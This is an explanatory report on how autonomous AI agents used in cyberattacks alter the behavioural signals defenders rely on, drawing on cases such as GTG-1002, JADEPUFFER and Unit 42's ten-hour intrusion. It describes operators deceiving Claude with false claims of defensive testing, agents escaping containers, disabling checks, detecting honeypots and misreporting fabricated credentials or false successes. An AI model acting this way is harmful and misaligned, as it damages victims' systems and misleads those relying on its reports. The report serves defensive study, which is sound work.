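# How autonomous AI attackers change the behavior that defenders look for

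## How defenders profile attackers, and what an autonomous agent is

Intrusion detection means using computer records to discover that someone has entered a network without permission. One of the most useful kinds of evidence is the intruder's behavior, including its speed, choice of tools, order of steps, and response to a failed login. Until recently, the intruder was either a person or a program whose every step a person had written beforehand. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a different case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, had the company's language model, Claude, do roughly 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Defenders developed their detection methods for human intruders, and how well those methods work in cases like this one depends on what they measure.

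### From telemetry to a judgment

Defenders work from telemetry, which is the record of logins, programs starting, network connections, and requests to cloud services. Almost all of it comes from ordinary work, so they first have to filter it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a research design for a security operations center (the team that watches an organization's alerts), filters logins by raising an alert when one machine starts more than 25 within 10 seconds. This threshold is meant to catch attackers trying passwords across many accounts while letting through the regular bursts that scheduled jobs produce. After an alert, a trained model proposes a response, a language model explains the proposal to the analyst, and a second language model checks that the evidence supports it. A person must then click to approve the response before anything on the network changes.

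Analysts need context to interpret an alert. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network they have entered, and technicians run it to fix connections. Recording each use makes sense, but sending an alert each time would overwhelm analysts. Logins with valid accounts pose the same problem, because both employees and intruders with stolen passwords produce them. These events can become suspicious in combination, such as when the settings command is followed by a login to a server the employee has never used, and then by a large transfer out of the network at four in the morning.

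The judgment also depends on which records the defender kept. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents investigate 370 cases built from 56 reconstructed attacks, under different logging conditions. When the agents had only the logs from individual machines, the share of attacker actions they could support with evidence fell by just 1.6 percentage points, but many of the supported actions were different. The agents no longer had sufficient support for 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the evidence for those actions was still recoverable.

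### Indicators, behavior and the Pyramid of Pain

Fixed indicators are the simplest things to search for in telemetry. Examples are the network address of an attacker's server and the hash of a malicious file (a short string computed from the file's contents that in practice identifies it). Behavior is less exactly defined and covers what the attacker does, regardless of the address or file used.

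The security analyst David Bianco ranked the two in a blog post, *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). The occasion was a report by the security firm Mandiant on a Chinese hacking group. Defenders had seized on its long list of domain names and paid much less attention to an appendix on the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools. Bianco thought this was the wrong way round, and ordered indicators by how much trouble an attacker has when a defender detects and blocks them:

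- Hashes are at the bottom. Changing a single bit of a file gives it a new hash.
- Network addresses cost an attacker almost nothing to replace. Domain names cost slightly more, because someone has to register and pay for them, and a new one can take a day or two to work everywhere.
- Traces on the network or on a machine, such as an odd string that a tool sends with each web request, force the attacker to work out what gave the tool away and then to fix it.
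- Losing a whole tool means finding or writing another and learning to use it well.
- At the top are tactics, techniques and procedures, the attacker's way of working. An attacker who loses these has to learn new behavior or give up.

Each level of the pyramid ranks above the one below because changing it takes attackers more time for research, programming and practice. Software that does this work cheaply could shrink the differences between levels, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some evidence of this. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic labels GTG-20006, had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware when they did. This is strong evidence about the lower and middle levels, which cover files and tools, but much weaker evidence about the top, since the group still phished, stole credentials and copied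 mailboxes, as espionage groups did before.

Rules that detect behavior can raise false alarms. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) explains how a center run by MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the ATT&CK catalog, scores detection rules by how hard they are to evade. A rule's author first looks for events that occur however an attacker carries out a technique. Some of those events also occur when an administrator does legitimate work, so the author then has to narrow the rule to limit false alarms without missing real attacks.

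### How ATT&CK describes behavior

ATT&CK began in 2013 in a MITRE research project. One team imitated known intruders on a monitored part of MITRE's own network, another tried to detect them, and both needed the same names for the same actions. The public version released in 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The part covering business networks now has 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

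MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* uses password theft to explain the levels. The tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, here to get credentials. The technique is the general method, here copying credentials from the operating system's storage. A sub-technique narrows this to one particular store. The procedure is what one attacker did, for instance using a scripting tool that comes with Windows to read passwords from the memory of the process that handles logins. A single procedure can involve several techniques. The tactics have no fixed order because an attacker's aims change during an operation.

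A behavior profile combines such labels with timing, sequence and habit. It can help an analyst recognize a type of attack, but it is unreliable for identifying the attacker because many groups use the same techniques. Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an intrusion on techniques alone. An attacker's skill has also become a poor clue to their identity. Anthropic found a hacktivist with stolen access keys and a state espionage operator both sustaining campaigns against many victims, work that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people.

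### The human limits behind a profile

Much of what makes a human intruder recognizable comes from human limits, which profiles rarely state because nobody needed to. A person does one thing at a time, so the steps of an intrusion tend to form a single thread. A person also has to read a result before acting on it, which leaves gaps of seconds or minutes between commands. People sleep and keep working hours, and investigators have long used the daily rhythm of an intrusion to guess the intruder's time zone. People stick to tools they know because learning new ones takes effort, which is why Bianco's pyramid places tools near the top. They also get tired, so they mistype, skip dull checks, and give up on a target after many failed attempts.

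A well-staffed group can avoid some of these limits by working in shifts or dividing up the targets. An agent may still be subject to some of them. For example, if its operator has to approve certain moves, its activity may show a gap while the operator sleeps.

### What an agent is

"A chatbot answers; an agent acts," write Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of AI agents that employees run without permission. By their definition an agent is software that reaches a language model, runs a loop turning the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. An intrusion agent works the same way:

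1. The operator gives it a goal, such as finding a way into a certain organization.
2. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model this goal, along with a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
3. The model replies with an action, for instance a request to scan a machine or to try a login.
4. The harness carries out the action.
5. The harness passes the result back to the model. It may change the result on the way, for example by masking a password.
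6. The model reads the result and picks the next action. The loop repeats until the model judges the goal complete, the harness reaches a limit or the operator steps in.

A campaign that came to light in July 2026 shows how little the operator may have to do. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the operator sent a single instruction over Telegram. The agent then weighed the severity of software flaws against how widely people used each product, and chose a new target itself.

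Of the six steps, only the fourth touches the victim. Whatever the model considered and rejected stays on the attacker's side.

### Four kinds of attacker

Press reports often use the terms "AI attacks" and "automated attacks" for four things. These differ in who decides the next step, and when.

| Attacker | Who chooses the next step | When | What the victim may notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
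| Person at a keyboard | The person | During the intrusion, after reading each result | Pauses, and changes of plan |
| Fixed script or worm | The script's author | Before the attack begins | The same sequence on every target, at machine speed |
| Person asking a chatbot for help | The person, with advice | During the intrusion, after reading the result and the advice | Much the same as for a person alone, sometimes with code that a model wrote |
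| Agent | The model, within the operator's goal | During the intrusion, after each result | Quick steps that change with the results |

In an SC Media commentary, *When are attacks truly driven by AI?*, Douglas McKee of the security firm Rapid7 distinguishes attacks that follow preset steps from attacks in which an AI model makes decisions as they unfold. WannaCry and Mirai, malware that spread by itself across huge numbers of machines, did enormous damage by repeating preset steps. McKee puts a wave of break-ins through Fortinet firewalls in nearly the same class. The attackers chained more steps together and handled errors better, and AI may have helped them write the scripts, but he saw no evidence that a model was making decisions during the attacks.

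Knowing that an attacker used AI is not enough to tell which kind of attack the victim faced. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and 80% of them had misused Claude Code, a tool that can act as an agent. But the most common type of use, at 69% of accounts, was developing capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used a model for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine or account to others. An attacker can use an agent on their own computer to write a script, then run only the script against the victim.

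### Why speed cannot separate a script from an agent

Speed is the most obvious difference between an agent and a person, and it does help to tell those two apart. Reworr and Volkov measured it for *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), a project built on decoy systems that record what attackers do. In tests before the launch, their own agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, where human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Once the decoys were online, however, most of the bots that attacked them also replied in under 1.7 seconds. There was no reason to think that most of these were language models. A fast reply pointed to a machine of some sort. (The test agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model; newer models that reason at length before acting may well be slower.)

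Canale and Soulis formalize a more general version of this problem. Let β(p) be everything observable about how a program p behaves, and ι(p) the identities attached to it, such as the product's name and the remote service it talks to. Two programs a and b are "behavioural twins" if β(a) = β(b) while ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Any detector f that uses only β must give f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. In their tests on one Windows workstation, two simple behavioral rules flagged every such twin.

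Canale and Soulis studied office software, and an attacker's agent is harder to detect in one respect. On an employee's laptop, the defender can often see a connection to a model provider, which reveals the agent, but an intruder's agent usually runs on the intruder's own machine, where the victim can't see it. Still, the argument covers only programs that behave identically, and the two rules checked only which programs started which others and whether a connection existed. Canale and Soulis leave open that richer features could work, such as the link between the end of a model's response and the command that follows. For an intrusion, the promising feature is how each step depends on the result of the previous one. A script can branch only where its author foresaw the need, so it can't respond to an error message that nobody planned for, as an agent can.

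### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody sees the whole of an agent's attack, and published findings differ partly because their authors were looking from different places.

A model provider can see the operator's instructions, the model's replies and the results that the harness sends back. It cannot see what the attacker does with another company's model, or with one running on the attacker's own hardware. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. A record of the conversation also does not establish what happened on the target's systems, because Claude often overstated its findings to the GTG-1002 operators and sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Guru and colleagues included only those banned accounts for which they had enough detail to assign ATT&CK techniques, so their percentages describe well-documented misuse that Anthropic caught, and may not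 hold for attackers in general.

The victim's telemetry, by contrast, records the requests that arrived and the commands that ran, but not the instructions behind them. In *JADEPUFFER*, an analysis from the cloud security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) concluded from traces of this kind that an agent had carried out an extortion attack on a database. But he had no access to the agent's instructions or configuration, so he could not determine whether the payment address in the ransom note came from the operator or was made up by the model. It is therefore unclear whether the operator could have collected the money.

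Defenders occasionally get to see an attacker's own server. The campaign run from Telegram became public because the agent started a file server in its home directory, which exposed everything there. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of Palo Alto Networks, could then use session logs and configuration files to identify the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the team could watch the attackers trying out various attacks (*Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*). An exposed server gives the fullest view anyone gets of a real operation, but it depends on the attacker making a mistake, and operations where that happens may not be typical. The files also cannot show which alerts, if any, the attacks triggered on the victims' systems.

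Researchers can control the conditions in honeypots and laboratories. A honeypot's designer decides what an intruder must do to get further, and can choose steps that reveal something about the intruder. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys this way in *Say Shibboleth*. A defender running a honeypot still sees only what reaches it, and misses attackers who never find it or who recognize it. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which a suitably prompted agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time. In a laboratory, researchers choose the model, harness and goal, so they know for certain which ones produced each trace, which a victim almost never does. Real attackers, however, may choose different ones.

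## How fast agent-run intrusions move

When the steps of an intrusion run one after another, its total length is the time the steps take to run plus the gaps between them. A person spends the gaps reading output, thinking and typing. An agent also has to read and decide, but it usually does so in seconds, which shortens the gaps. It shortens the steps themselves much less, because a network scan or a large download takes about the same time whoever starts it.

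Agents also save time by working in parallel. If several agents split the job, T depends only on the longest chain of steps where each step needs the previous one's result. Human teams also divide work, but finding ten more skilled people is slow and expensive, while an operator can start ten more agents almost immediately.

### The pace of recorded intrusions

Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, describe campaigns tracked by Unit 42 in which attackers used agents to automate break-ins. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports more than 10 of these campaigns between July and September 2026. The attackers first planted a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets an outsider run commands there, then handed over to an agent. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity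 spread over two days, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. While a human was in control, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds. The two figures are hard to compare directly because a few long pauses can raise an average, so the agent's typical gap may have been well under 10.5 seconds.

Some bursts of activity are faster. *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack that ran more than 1,100 model-driven commands within minutes.

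Averaged over a whole operation, the pace can look much more ordinary. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion by an agent. OpenAI then confirmed that its models had driven the intrusion during an evaluation with safety classifiers switched off. *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* (Cardiet, 2026) reports roughly 17,600 actions over 4.5 days, or one every 22 seconds on average, with no person directing the individual steps. But at one point, after impersonating an account with too many permissions, the agent gained full control of two groups of servers within a second.

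| Intrusion | Recorded activity | Period | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 at its peak (Anthropic) | Thousands of requests | Not published | A fraction of a second |
| Web-shell campaign (Faisal) | About 800 different commands | 140 active minutes | 10.5 seconds |
| Hugging Face (Cardiet) | About 17,600 actions | 4.5 days | 22 seconds |
| A longer web-shell campaign (Faisal) | More than 8,000 commands | 12 days | About 2 minutes |

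The intervals in the three lower rows come from simple division, and the units differ from row to row. The 4.5-day and 12-day periods include any time the agent was idle, so those two averages understate how fast it moved when active.

### What slows an agent down

An agent has to wait for the model on every pass through its loop. In a single chain of 800 commands, an extra second per response adds about 13 minutes.

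Waiting for an operator's approval can take far longer than that. False results also slow the agent down. If a model reports a password that doesn't work, a program can detect the error in seconds by trying it. But if the model reports a document as secret when it is on the public web, it may take someone who knows the subject to notice, and until then the agent may keep building on the mistake. The GTG-1002 campaign had both problems.

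### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators had built a framework around Claude Code. When they entered a target, the framework split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or testing a credential, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. To get the model to cooperate, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. The framework kept separate records for each target, so reconnaissance could run against several organizations at once. It also saved its findings in structured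 files, which let an operation stop and resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct its progress.

At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published this as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) But whole stages still took hours. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours, from scanning a target to exploring its internal services, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking a database and sorting its contents, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal. By these figures, the operator accounted for about 1 to 14 percent of the combined time.

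Human operators still decided whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and which data to exfiltrate and keep. They made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explains that Claude did not start testing a target until a person had reviewed its list of findings.

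The review times don't include time spent waiting for a reviewer. According to CyberScoop, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. If Claude finished a stage at 6 p.m. on a Friday, its report could sit for 63 hours before a ten-minute review. So an attack that ran at several requests per second could still pause outside its operators' office hours.

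Claude also made things up, including credentials that did not work, and presented public information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. In November 2025, Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It would be unwise to count on that obstacle now, because eight months later the Hugging Face agent got into a real company's systems with nobody checking its steps.

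Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tactical work. If those percentages measure the labor a human team would have needed, and people did their remaining share at the usual pace, even an infinitely fast model could have made the operation at most five to ten times as fast, because the human share would still take as long as before. Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten. He also told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did beforehand.

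### How good the evidence is

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published little they could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report had no indicators of compromise, such as file hashes, and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that without public indicators other organizations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. He also suggested Claude's false reports might explain why so few of the 30 or so attempts succeeded.

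The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected harsher reactions. One offensive security specialist complained that the report did not map the attack to ATT&CK or identify the tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. His accusation is about Anthropic's motives and doesn't affect whether the request rates are right.

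Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, objected that nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done as well. The group relied heavily on ordinary network scanners and password crackers, which are fast without a model. Anthropic wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". Tempo alone does not prove this, though Anthropic also had its records of Claude's work. The security firm Volexity cited tempo, the variety of the campaigns and some nonsensical decisions when it concluded that another group was using language models, and it warned that no single data point was conclusive.

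### Unit 42's ten-hour case

A case from September 2026 has more support from the victim's side. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* is an account by investigators who responded to the incident. An attacker used agents to get through a company's network in less than 10 hours, using more than 50 ATT&CK techniques:

1. The attacker got in through an interface that the company exposed to the internet, and an agent mapped the services behind it.
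2. Other agents searched the company's code for passwords and access tokens that programmers had left in it.
3. With those tokens the attacker entered the system where the company stored its secrets, and took administrator credentials.
4. The attacker misused the pipeline that automatically builds and releases the company's software to get keys to its cloud accounts.
5. The keys gave access to the company's own AI models, which the attacker then used as infrastructure for further moves, at the company's expense.

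None of this needed a new kind of attack. Unit 42 attributes the speed to agents that read each tool's raw output and quickly took the next step. It also found calls to several models in parallel, and files that passed information between agents and sessions. The agents set up several independent ways back into the network, including access keys, cloud identities and the build pipeline. This can slow the defenders' response, since closing one leaves the others open.

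A person remained in charge of the intrusion. Unit 42 says the attacker "sets objectives and makes consequential decisions" while the agents carry them out. An analyst quoted in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) likewise called it a human-directed intrusion with delegated tactical work. It is unclear how much of the ten hours the agents spent waiting for human decisions.

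Branch protection stopped one of the attacker's moves, an attempt to plant backdoors in the files the company uses to build its cloud systems. Branch protection is a set of rules on a code repository that blocks changes unless they meet certain conditions, such as approval by another person. Working faster doesn't get an agent past an approval requirement, because the change still has to wait for that person.

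News reports often repeated Unit 42's statement that the same work would normally take people around two weeks. This is an estimate of what several red teams (people who attack an organization to test it) would need, and Unit 42 did not time a human doing the same work. It is also unclear whether two weeks means 336 hours around the clock, which would make the agents about 34 times as fast, or 80 working hours, which would make them eight times as fast.

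The attacker said during ransom negotiations that they had used frontier models and agent frameworks built for attacks, but they had a reason to exaggerate their abilities because they were demanding money. Unit 42's own findings support the general claim that AI was involved, and include scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated.

The case is often called a ransomware attack, as Unit 42 first called it. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files, but Unit 42 describes no encryption. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, compared the versions of Unit 42's account and found that a correction on September 3 had changed "ransomware attack" to "ransom attack".

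### More automation has not always meant less time

Cardiet, of the security firm Vectra AI, compared the Unit 42 case with others she had read about. In one, a person apparently helped by language models had code running in a victim's cloud within eight minutes. A criminal group using no AI went from access to deploying its ransomware in under 17 hours. Two much more automated operations took longest, with the Hugging Face agent taking 4.5 days and a near-autonomous framework aimed at government systems taking about four.

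Cardiet concludes that an operation's length depends on how tightly its objective is defined, not on how much of the work a model did. The effect of the objective is hard to establish from so few cases, especially since their durations were measured to different endpoints. The eight-minute intrusion had only reached the point of running code, while the ten-hour one covers a whole chain of systems. But the comparison is a good reason not to infer an operation's length from its request rate. The government campaign went through 12 waves of attacks with up to eight sub-agents in each, and an agent that can explore more options may spend longer exploring them.

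### Breakout time, the usual baseline

Security companies often measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time from first access to the first lateral movement. CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its *Global Threat Report* that the average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies that breakout time fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes.

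CrowdStrike credits AI with accelerating attacks, but the average combines intrusions with and without AI, and there is no separate figure for either. Attackers have had other ways to save time. In the same year, CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections, as intruders used valid credentials and trusted connections. A criminal who logs in with a stolen password can skip installing anything. CrowdStrike also counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", but that includes groups that use AI anywhere in their work, perhaps only to write phishing messages. To isolate the effect of agents, researchers would have to compare agent-run and human-run intrusions that began with the same kind of access to similar networks.

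Average breakout time leaves out some fast thefts. CrowdStrike notes that attackers who take over a cloud account often need no lateral movement, and without it there is no breakout to time. Its later *Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a case in which criminals who tricked people over the phone went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, went further at the company's conference in September 2026. According to an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026), his message was that there is no breakout time any more, only "runtime". Another analyst welcomed the warning but noted that such attacks were not yet happening at scale. At the same conference, CrowdStrike was launching a product for automated attack and defense, and Meyers was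 still quoting the 29-minute average.

### A response-time calculation

How much these speeds matter to a defender depends on how long the defender takes to respond. This example uses invented times and assumes, in the defender's favor, that an alert appears as soon as the intruder gets in.

| Stage of the response (invented times) | Minutes | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage: an analyst opens the alert and decides that it is serious | 8 | 8 |
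| Investigation: the team finds out which accounts and machines the intruder controls | 20 | 28 |
| Containment: the team locks the accounts and isolates the machines | 12 | 40 |

If a breakout takes 29 minutes, the team finishes investigating one minute before it and contains the intruder 11 minutes after it. At the web-shell agent's average of one command every 10.5 seconds, an intruder could run about 63 more commands in those 11 minutes. Ordinary improvements, such as cutting the investigation from 20 minutes to nine, could close the gap. Even then, the team would probably be too late in most intrusions, because the 29-minute figure is an average. A few slow intrusions can raise an average considerably, so more than half of all breakouts may well take less than 29 minutes.

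If the intruder does the damage in a two-minute burst, it is over before the analyst finishes triage, and the response ends 38 minutes too late. Cutting the investigation no longer helps, because containment alone takes 12 minutes. To stop such a burst, the defender needs something that acts without a person, such as automated containment, or a barrier already in place, like the branch protection in Unit 42's case.

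Short bursts of attacker activity vary in what they achieve. CrowdStrike recorded attackers exploiting a victim's access to AI models to send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 per second. This was costly for the victim, but the number of requests is weak evidence of whether the attackers got further into the network.

The same 40-minute response would be quick against the ten-hour intrusion, taking less than 7% of the time the attacker needed. The difficulty is getting the first alert and taking it seriously. Cardiet points out that each step in that case could pass as authorized when viewed alone, and that the records were spread over several systems. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the AI-based security system connected the scattered signals and recognized an attack, but it failed to rate the alert as critical and call in the staff on duty, so the company lost its time in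 what the table calls triage.

### Speed with choice

Malware that spreads by itself can move faster than any of these agents, because fixed code doesn't have to wait for a model to read a result. Cardiet describes worms that have been spreading since 2025 through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages that programmers install in their own software. A worm runs as soon as someone installs an infected package. It collects the access tokens on that machine, then publishes copies of itself through any packages the victim is allowed to change. The latest wave, which Elastic Security Labs identified in August 2026, had compromised over 400 packages. No model chose where the worm went next, although the attackers did steal keys to AI services.

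Defenders can study one copy of such a worm and learn what the others will do. The investigation may take 20 minutes or several days, but the same fix can then protect the next thousand machines. What defenders learn from investigating an agent is less reusable, because the agent's next move depends on what it has just found. The framework in the government campaign continuously ranked 14 possible chains of attack, so blocking one would have left 13 others to try. In Unit 42's case, the intruder failed to plant the backdoors but still used the stolen cloud keys to take over the company's AI models. A defender who had responded only to the failed backdoors would have been watching the wrong system, whether an agent or the person behind it chose to take over the models.

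## What agents do when a step fails

In most intrusions, some steps fail because a stolen password is out of date, a server replies in an unexpected format, or a tool is missing. Defenders can learn something about the attacker from the next step, because only a person or a model that has read the error can respond to its content.

### One failed login, three intruders

Suppose an intruder has the password of a backup account and tries it on a file server, but the company disabled the account last week. The server logs each refusal with its reason. A detection rule raises an alert when it counts five identical failures (same account, same source, same reason) within ten minutes. In these three invented logs, the intruder is a script, a person and an agent:

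- The script fails at 02:00:00 and tries again every two seconds, ten times in all, because its author fixed that number in advance. Then it starts on the next server. The rule raises an alert at the fifth failure, eight seconds in.
- The person fails at 14:10:05, suspects a typing mistake and fails again at 14:10:20. The log then shows nothing for nine minutes while she reads through her notes. At 14:19 she logs in with another account. The rule has counted two identical failures, too few for an alert.
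- The agent fails at 02:00:00. Nine seconds later it looks up which accounts are still active. At 02:00:21 it tries one of them with a password it found earlier, and the server refuses because that account has no rights there. At 02:00:34 it uses the account on a server where it does have rights, and gets in. The rule has counted two different failures, once each.

A low count doesn't rule out a script, since the script's author could have made it stop at the first error. The agent's log is unusual because each step responds to the previous error, as the person's steps do, but follows it within seconds.

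### How JADEPUFFER corrected its errors

Clark's account of JADEPUFFER, the database extortion case that Sysdig published on July 1, 2026, gives exact times for a correction of this kind. The agent got in through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It then attacked a second server, which held a database and a service that stores settings for other programs, and tried to make itself an administrator of that service:

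| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
| --- | --- |
| 19:34:24 | Added a new administrator account |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in with the account and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried the service's default login, and prepared a simpler password for the new account |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and created it again, using a different method to compute the stored form of the password |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

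Clark highlights the 31 seconds between the failed login and the corrective script. The login worked 11 seconds later. A rule counting identical failures would have counted one failure for the new account.

Clark argues that a person would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the failure, find its cause and write 15 lines of code to fix it. This is plausible, but he did not time anyone, and a person pasting in a chatbot's answer might be nearly as fast. The case for an agent is stronger because similar corrections recur throughout the session, which contained more than 600 distinct payloads (here, pieces of code sent to run on a target). When the agent asked a storage service for data in one format and received another, its next script parsed the format it had received. When a forged login token failed because the company had replaced the default secret, the agent dropped that approach.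 When a deletion failed because other data depended on the data being deleted, the next script turned off the check that had blocked it and turned the check back on afterwards.

It is harder to know whether the agent understood each error. The script that fixed the login changed both the password and the method used to hash it, so its success does not show which change mattered. The script also checked that the software for the new method was available, which suggests that the agent suspected the old method was the problem.

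Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes a longer series of corrections from July, when the same operator returned to the Langflow server. The agent tried to download a ransomware program, but the file did not arrive. It then wrote scripts to escape the container (the sealed-off environment in which Langflow ran) and start the program on the machine underneath. Clark counts six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds, each correcting a specific failure in the one before. The gaps between versions ranged from 22 seconds to two minutes and 24 seconds.

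The agent spent five minutes improving its delivery method, but may not have fixed the original problem, the failed download. Sysdig's researchers found the ransomware on the attacker's server under a slightly different name from the one the agent had requested. The final script still tried to copy the program from the folder where the download should have put it. Unless the file got there some other way, the script had nothing to copy.

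### An agent that changed its target

The agent that Unit 42 traced to DeepSeek and Hermes Agent looked for other victims when its attack failed. The recovered session, from May 7, 2026, also began with Langflow. The agent found 84 installations on the internet and identified one as vulnerable. Its attack failed because the target did not have the settings needed to exploit the flaw. The agent wrote that it was "stuck" and that the number of exploitable systems was "probably 0".

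The agent then abandoned Langflow and compared how widely people used ten product families. After searching public attack code for recent flaws, it chose n8n, a program for automating workflows, with 647,017 installations visible worldwide and 25,209 in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three vulnerable ones. The attack needed a web form that accepted files without a login. The most promising target had three forms, but all three required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 further systems without finding a suitable form, and the recovered record ends there.

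Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the first one. This is consistent with an agent working alone, but the record is too incomplete to be proof.

The agent was sensible to abandon these targets, since repeating an attack would not have changed their settings. Moving on also left little for any one victim to notice. The owner of an n8n server might have seen a version check and perhaps one failed attempt. A rule that counts failures on a single system would have recorded almost nothing, even though the agent failed to break into any of its targets.

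The operator's confirmed successes came from manual work. He stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 servers belonging to others. He also kept returning to a government body in Malaysia over several days, adjusting the attack's settings as he went. In this operation, the person was more persistent with a single target than the agent was. This may be because he cared more about that target, while the agent was choosing Chinese systems indiscriminately.

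### Mistakes that return no error

JADEPUFFER never corrected its most serious mistake. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items and deleted the originals. Its script generated a random key and printed it once, but didn't store it or send it anywhere. As Clark points out, the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. Nothing in the encryption step failed, so no error message prompted the agent to check it again. The agent returned to the ransom note two minutes later, but only to add the number of encrypted items.

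The security company ZeroFox called the payloads that autonomous agents produce unreliable and expected them to lead to extortion demands that fail. The ransomware that JADEPUFFER's operator used later in July no longer had this flaw. It encrypts each key with a second key, and only the operator holds the matching key needed to decrypt it, so the operator can sell a way to recover the files. It is unknown whether a person or a model noticed the original mistake.

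The file server that exposed the DeepSeek agent's operator also started without an error, so the agent got no sign that it was sharing the wrong folder. The operator had been careful elsewhere and emptied his exploit folders after use.

In laboratory tests, agents often mistake failure for success. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three systems for penetration testing, which means attacking a target with permission to find its weaknesses. Each system ran with two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, on 20 targets with publicly known flaws, three times per target. The systems reported success in 132 of the 360 runs, but when the researchers checked the full records, only 69 of those successes were valid. In one run, the server answered an attack with an error, and the system continued as if it had run a command on the server.

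If an agent reports a success that didn't happen, a later step that relies on it can fail, and the victim may be able to see that failure. For instance, the credentials that Claude invented in the GTG-1002 campaign would have failed when anyone tried to use them. Such a failed login has no apparent cause in the victim's log, because the mistake happened on the attacker's side.

### How often agents repeat themselves

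Estimates of how often agents repeat themselves vary widely, largely because researchers define repetition differently. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, used the narrowest definition. It covered two unnamed open models solving hacking puzzles, and counted cases where an agent made exactly the same tool call for at least three turns in a row. Yu and colleagues examined 291 failed runs using a much broader definition, which included repeating a strategy that had already proved wrong.

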